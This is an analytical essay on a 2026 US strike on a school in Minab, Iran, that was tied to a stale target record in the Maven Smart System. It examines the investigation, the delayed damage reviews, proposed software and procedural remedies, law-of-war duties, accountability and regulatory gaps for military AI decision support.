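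The United States and Israel chose when to begin, and a naval base cannot move, so a base worth striking on Saturday would probably still have been worth striking on Sunday. Delay is riskier when the target can move, as a commander or launcher can.

A better vision model would probably have made little difference. Maven's published accuracy scores measure how well it recognises objects in images, and no public account describes a model misclassifying an image of the school as a naval base. Even a model that recognised buildings perfectly would not have helped if nobody had used it to examine the school.

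The best case for AI is that it could have compared the record with sources that no analyst had time to read. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Matching a Persian listing to coordinates and noticing that it conflicts with a military record takes some skill, but language models could probably do this by 2026. The military either had not arranged for a model to do so or had not acted on the result, which is mainly a failure of integration under the definitions used so far.

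Such a search would also produce false alarms. Iran has clinics, shops and schools near many of its bases, so the model might flag 100 of 1,000 targets when only two or three were wrong. Reviewing 100 targets is far less work than reviewing 1,000, but commanders in a hurry might dismiss these alerts too, especially after the first 20 turned out to be false.

In the Minab strike, data connections and approval procedures mattered more than the quality of the model. This case cannot show how often the same is true of other strikes. It drew this much attention because so many children died, whereas if a vision model mistook a lorry for a launcher on an empty road, the mistake might never be discovered.

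### The delayed damage review

One source told CNN that military officials knew "within days" how the mistake had happened and that old information was obviously the cause. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible.

The third stage is a deeper review, usually by the DIA, of all the available imagery and intelligence. It covers what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Nobody had ordered this review by early July. Three sources told Cohen that such a review almost always immediately follows a noteworthy strike, and some considered the omission unprecedented.

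A US official disagreed and said that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the two could not happen at once because the case required a body independent of Central Command and of the agencies involved in the strike. This argument has some merit, since the DIA oversees the database that contained the error. But one of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have gone ahead, and a DIA review would not have had to decide who was at fault.

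The sources suspected a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment found that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, contrary to what Trump had said. This angered the White House and Defense Secretary Hegseth, and the DIA's director later lost his job. If officials avoid such reviews because the results may embarrass them, they lose their best evidence of whether fast targeting is militarily effective.

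The delay mattered because the campaign was continuing. Even if US forces had kept up the first day's rate for a week, about 6,000 of the 13,000 targets would have remained when the first two stages were complete. Commanders could have ordered a check of every remaining target that had an alert about old data. It is not publicly known whether they did. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so only a handful of officers could see them. Staff who were still choosing targets could have used the interviews to avoid the same mistake.

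Quick damage reports would not necessarily have revealed the targeting error in Minab. The first stage of damage assessment establishes whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In Minab it did, so a system that updated its target list from these reports alone would have recorded a success. To discover the error, someone had to compare the result with evidence of what the building was.

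The Army had also stopped funding a data platform, due for first use in October 2025, that would have given the military a standard way to record incidents of civilian harm. In May 2026 the commander overseeing the war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The inspector general's findings appeared the same day. The platform could have shown whether similar mistakes were recurring, though it might not have prevented the school strike, because it would have recorded harm after it happened.

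### What remains unpublished

An officer from outside Central Command led the main investigation and submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command then kept the report for further examination. An official explained that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

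In June the UN mission asked the US government for information and meetings and got no answer. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth asking him to provide a release date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. No release had been reported by early December.

The full report may show whether anyone vetted the target, how many other targets carried the same alerts and who decided to bypass them. Maven's records may show how heavily staff relied on the system, if they include what evidence appeared on the screen and how long each person spent before accepting the school as a target.

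## Remedies and rules proposed after Minab, 2026

While the Pentagon kept its investigation private, Central Command changed its targeting software and procedures to help staff notice bad records. Former officials considered the Pentagon's loss of civilian-protection staff more important. Human rights groups blame the pace of AI-assisted attacks, which they say leaves people too little time to judge each attack. A force could combine some of these remedies, but others conflict because some of the groups want to remove the software that Central Command is improving.

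### Software that checks the record

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the Maven Smart System after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more open-source intelligence, such as public maps and business listings, and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

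The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, had already recommended some of this in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. The ICRC supported using public sources to find civilians and civilian buildings in cities, and asked developers to show users how current the underlying data is.

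Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the main one, so when an entry is flagged in Maven, someone else has to change it. An analyst who sees the flag might take a school off tomorrow's target list, but another headquarters could retrieve the old label next month if nobody has corrected the database. The 2019 finding about the Minab school was lost in a similar way, in a tool with no link to the database.

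Letting software rewrite the records by itself is risky because an enemy could post a false listing for a clinic at the address of a missile depot, and a program that accepted the listing would protect the depot. Having a person approve each correction reduces that risk but can create a backlog. If the software flags 100 records a day and staff resolve 60, 1,200 flags will be waiting after 30 days. More staff would help, as would a more accurate model that raises fewer false flags.

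Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors, according to The Yeshiva World. Supporters of the changes can reply that a check can be worthwhile without catching every error.

There appear to be no public figures on how many errors the new checks catch. Central Command could run the new software on its target list from the day before the war, but finding the Minab school would prove little, because the engineers made the changes with that case in mind. A better test would be to plant other errors in a list, such as clinics labelled as depots, and count how many reach the approving commander. The ICRC recommends retesting a system whenever a modification changes how it works.

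### Restoring people and procedure

In 2022, the Pentagon began building a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that its plans included real-time maps of where civilians were and a deeper analysis of the risks to them before an attack. Its new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence employed people with targeting experience, including Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist, and his supervisor, who had been a targeter on a strike team and a war crimes investigator for the UN.

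Allam writes that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. By the end of that year the centre had lost more than three-quarters of its staff, although Hegseth had announced no formal decision. Officials involved in the internal review named staffing cuts as one of the causes of the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that also relays Bloomberg's reporting.

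Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible, but the Pentagon was still carrying out the plan when the cuts came, so there is little record to judge the programme by. Its staff had not corrected the school's entry even when the programme was at full strength.

Hegseth has made "lethality" his priority, and more reviewers could slow a force down. That risk matters less for fixed targets, because a larger staff could have rechecked the buildings on Central Command's list months before the war without delaying any strikes.

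Supporters of stronger procedures also want more checks on each target. A compromise between optional vetting and vetting every target would require vetting whenever a record or image passes a certain age. Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further, wanting a person to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. This rule would work better if it also required different evidence at different stages, such as a new image at one and a public map at another.

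The ICRC wants every user of a decision-support system to receive specific training, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the commanders who rely on it and the technicians who maintain it. Certification could require passing an examination, not just attending the training, and the examination could test whether operators check again when they see an old date. But experiments have not yet established that training makes people better at catching an AI's errors.

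Training also achieves little if the trained person cannot stop a strike. The officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft was commercial had no such power. A force could let a lawyer, analyst or civilian-harm specialist pause a planned strike until the commander overruled them in writing. Commanders might object that this divides responsibility for the mission or lets a target escape. Limiting pauses to strikes on fixed targets would answer much of the second objection. The commander would still make the final decision, and investigators would have a record of who had raised a doubt.

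Brian Hudson's article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls for a broader halt that would require the military to pause after grave civilian harm, allow an independent audit and account for the harm publicly. Pausing a whole campaign would give the enemy time to recover and a motive to fabricate incidents. A narrower rule could suspend only strikes that might share the same fault. After Minab, that rule would have suspended strikes on targets with old records while allowing attacks to continue on launchers that crews had just seen.

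### What the law requires of an attacker

These proposals build on duties that commanders already have. The main rules appear in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its core rules are also part of customary law, which binds all states.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may target combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects.
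- **Proportionality.** They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the military and humanitarian circumstances. A crew under missile attack may have seconds to check a target, while a staff planning the first day of a war may have months. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that a force can't choose a fast method of attack and then use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

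There is no formula for proportionality, and *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that lawyers ask what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. Under this reasonable-commander standard, a disastrous result does not by itself show that the decision was unlawful. Approving a strike may have been reasonable if nothing cast doubt on the target's record, but it is much harder to defend if the commander had dismissed a warning that the record was out of date.

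Software that hides weak evidence can make a commander's decision look more reasonable. The duty to verify partly corrects for this, because a commander can't plead ignorance of something a feasible check would have revealed.

Dorsey worries that decision-support systems will reduce proportionality to arithmetic. Fixed casualty cut-offs already encourage staff to ask whether an estimate is below a number instead of whether the harm would be excessive. Commanders can also anchor on a computer's first estimate. If the software forecasts four civilian deaths and a drone crew then reports that a market has opened next door, the commander might raise the figure to six when a fresh estimate would have been 30. Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War and warns that it could make civilian harm seem normal.

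Dorsey also argues that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity or an enemy's intentions. This argument is weaker in 2026, when language models can set out conflicting evidence and the legal case on each side. But in the ICRC's view, the law requires people to decide whether an attack is lawful and holds them accountable for that decision, however good the software is.

### Limiting speed or use

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held the hearing it had announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included officials from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, a scholar from the Carnegie Endowment and an ethics researcher. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics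 warn*, 2026).

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, explains how human approval of strikes could become a formality. People judging a strike need time to question assumptions and weigh uncertainty, and they have less of it when software produces recommendations faster than they can examine them.

Critics' proposals differ in how much AI they would leave in use. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. More than 200 groups and advocates issued it, according to CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*. Taken literally, the demand would also stop companies from supplying the checks that Central Command added after Minab.

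Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. One condition is that a system's speed and scale stay within its users' mental capacity. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call for a halt to AI-based target recommendations until international rules exist. Both proposals might still allow software that only looks for reasons not to attack, such as a playground beside a supposed barracks.

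The ICRC proposes limits on decision-support systems rather than a general halt. It would prohibit their use in nuclear command and in supplying targets to weapons that attack people autonomously, and would allow them only for tasks for which the armed forces have rigorously tested them.

A military could also keep the software but limit the number of targets to what its staff can review. If 50 qualified reviewers each work ten hours a day, and every target needs an hour from each of two reviewers, they can handle 250 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 would need 200 reviewers or have to cut each review to 15 minutes. Such a rule would force someone to approve shorter reviews openly, though it would not set how long a review should take.

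### The military case for speed

*As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators AI gives the United States an advantage in targeting and that "we absolutely have to stay ahead". Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, said in written testimony to the House in May that Maven's engineers had studied how people make decisions under pressure and built tools to "amplify human judgment". Stanley cited as evidence four times as many users, eight times as much daily AI data use and faster coordination of targeting in the Iran war. These figures show that staff used the software heavily but don't measure whether they made better decisions.

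Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, supports using AI to help select targets because it can go through data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* adds that analysts still verify intelligence, lawyers review it and Army doctrine leaves final approval to commanders. Critics mostly agree that commanders give final approval, but dispute how much judgement this involves when there are many targets to review and little time.

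The argument that delay leads to deaths is strongest for targets that can move or fire. Suppose checking a supposed launcher takes two hours, and there is a one-in-four chance that it fires a missile and kills two people in that time. Waiting would lead to 0.5 deaths on average. If one in 100 supposed launchers is really a vehicle carrying four civilians, a perfect check would prevent only 0.04 deaths on average.

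Delaying a strike on a warehouse that can neither move nor fire may bring almost no military disadvantage. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the building is a school with 150 people inside, the same check saves 0.15 lives on average. A commander may not legally skip a feasible check of the launcher just because the arithmetic favours skipping it. But the example suggests that limiting the tempo of strikes on fixed targets would do the most good while sacrificing the least military advantage.

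AI could also help protect civilians directly. The ICRC suggests using it to choose weapons that cause less incidental harm, recognise protective emblems and warn forces when civilians are nearby. There is little evidence that AI has protected civilians in practice, and Shabibi found none in the early use of Maven in Somalia. A force is more likely to get this benefit if it asks for tools that detect civilians as well as targets.

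*Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on technical performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement. This supports the view that how a model is integrated matters more than the model itself, but it is a legal argument rather than a measurement.

### Who answers for a shared error?

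The Minab error involved the staff who left the database entry unchanged, the company whose software used it, and the commanders who approved the strike. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whoever made the mistake. Criminal guilt is harder to establish because it depends on what a particular person knew and intended. An analyst who forgets to update a record may be careless but not guilty of a war crime.

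Admiral Cooper has testified publicly that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World. In that statement he acknowledged a connection but did not say who was at fault.

Suppliers also have duties, though less strict ones. Human Rights Watch points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in wars. A supplier could fairly say that its customer provided the wrong label, but that defence would be weaker if the supplier's software ranked old records highly or made their age hard to see. Secret contracts and classified systems make it hard for victims to learn which of these happened.

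The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* warns technology companies, which normally count as civilian, that their infrastructure can become a lawful target for one side if it makes an effective contribution to the other side's military action.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also want the Pentagon to keep readable records of the model's reasoning. The named officer could become a scapegoat for someone else's years-old database error, but an officer who expects to answer for a strike has a strong reason to ask how old the evidence is. The arrangement would be fairer if that officer could also delay the strike. The database entry could also name the person who last checked it. Investigators would also need to know what evidence appeared on the screen,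 because the model's stated reasoning may be made up.

### How far existing rules cover decision support

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action. It therefore applies to a missile that selects its own target, but not to software that proposes 1,000 targets for people to approve. International texts have similar gaps.

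| Text | Does it cover decision support? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Pentagon policy |
| House committee's 2027 defence bill | Yes, including planning, target development and the choice of weapons | Only if enacted |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Partly, through a check on AI-generated targets | Only if enacted |
| Additional Protocol I | Not by name, but its rules apply whatever software an attacker uses | Binding on its parties |
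| UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons | No | Talks, not a treaty |
| 2023 Political Declaration on military AI | In general terms | Not binding |
| UN General Assembly Resolution 80/58 | As part of military AI in general | Not binding |

The defence bill would direct the Pentagon to write guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He argues that a human planning staff has checks and balances, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. Bill Bender, a retired general, also supports oversight but doubts that officials would loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved.

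The separate House bill, introduced in July, would require human oversight of lethal AI-enabled weapons but exempt missile defence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would also require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The rule as Axios describes it might not have saved the school in Minab, because the military's database was a non-AI source and it confirmed the wrong label. The rule would be stronger if the second source had to be recent and independent of the first.

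Ansari (2026), a proposed House amendment, would require a report on how accurate the military's AI tools were, including false positives and negatives, and on whether any had acted without human confirmation. Most of the report would be unclassified, so it could supply some of the error figures missing from the public record.

Tsotniashvili, quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), argues that Congress should act because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives. A statute would be harder to undo, but also harder to update when the software changes.

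UN talks on autonomous weapons since 2013 have dealt only with lethal ones. Maven falls outside the working definition that Dorsey reproduces, because a person approves each strike. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, suggests that states consider separate negotiations on decision support, though it recognises that each approach has trade-offs. New talks could address problems such as stale data and hurried approval, but they could also draw attention away from the unfinished work on autonomous weapons.

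Resolution 80/58 led to informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026 on military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch criticizes earlier declarations for vague language about "responsibility" that can obscure duties states already have. One such duty is to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare under Additional Protocol I. The ICRC argues that these reviews must include decision-support systems that are part of the process for using a weapon, and that states must update the reviews whenever a change alters how a system works. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new language models, its lawyers would have to review Maven almost continuously to meet that standard.
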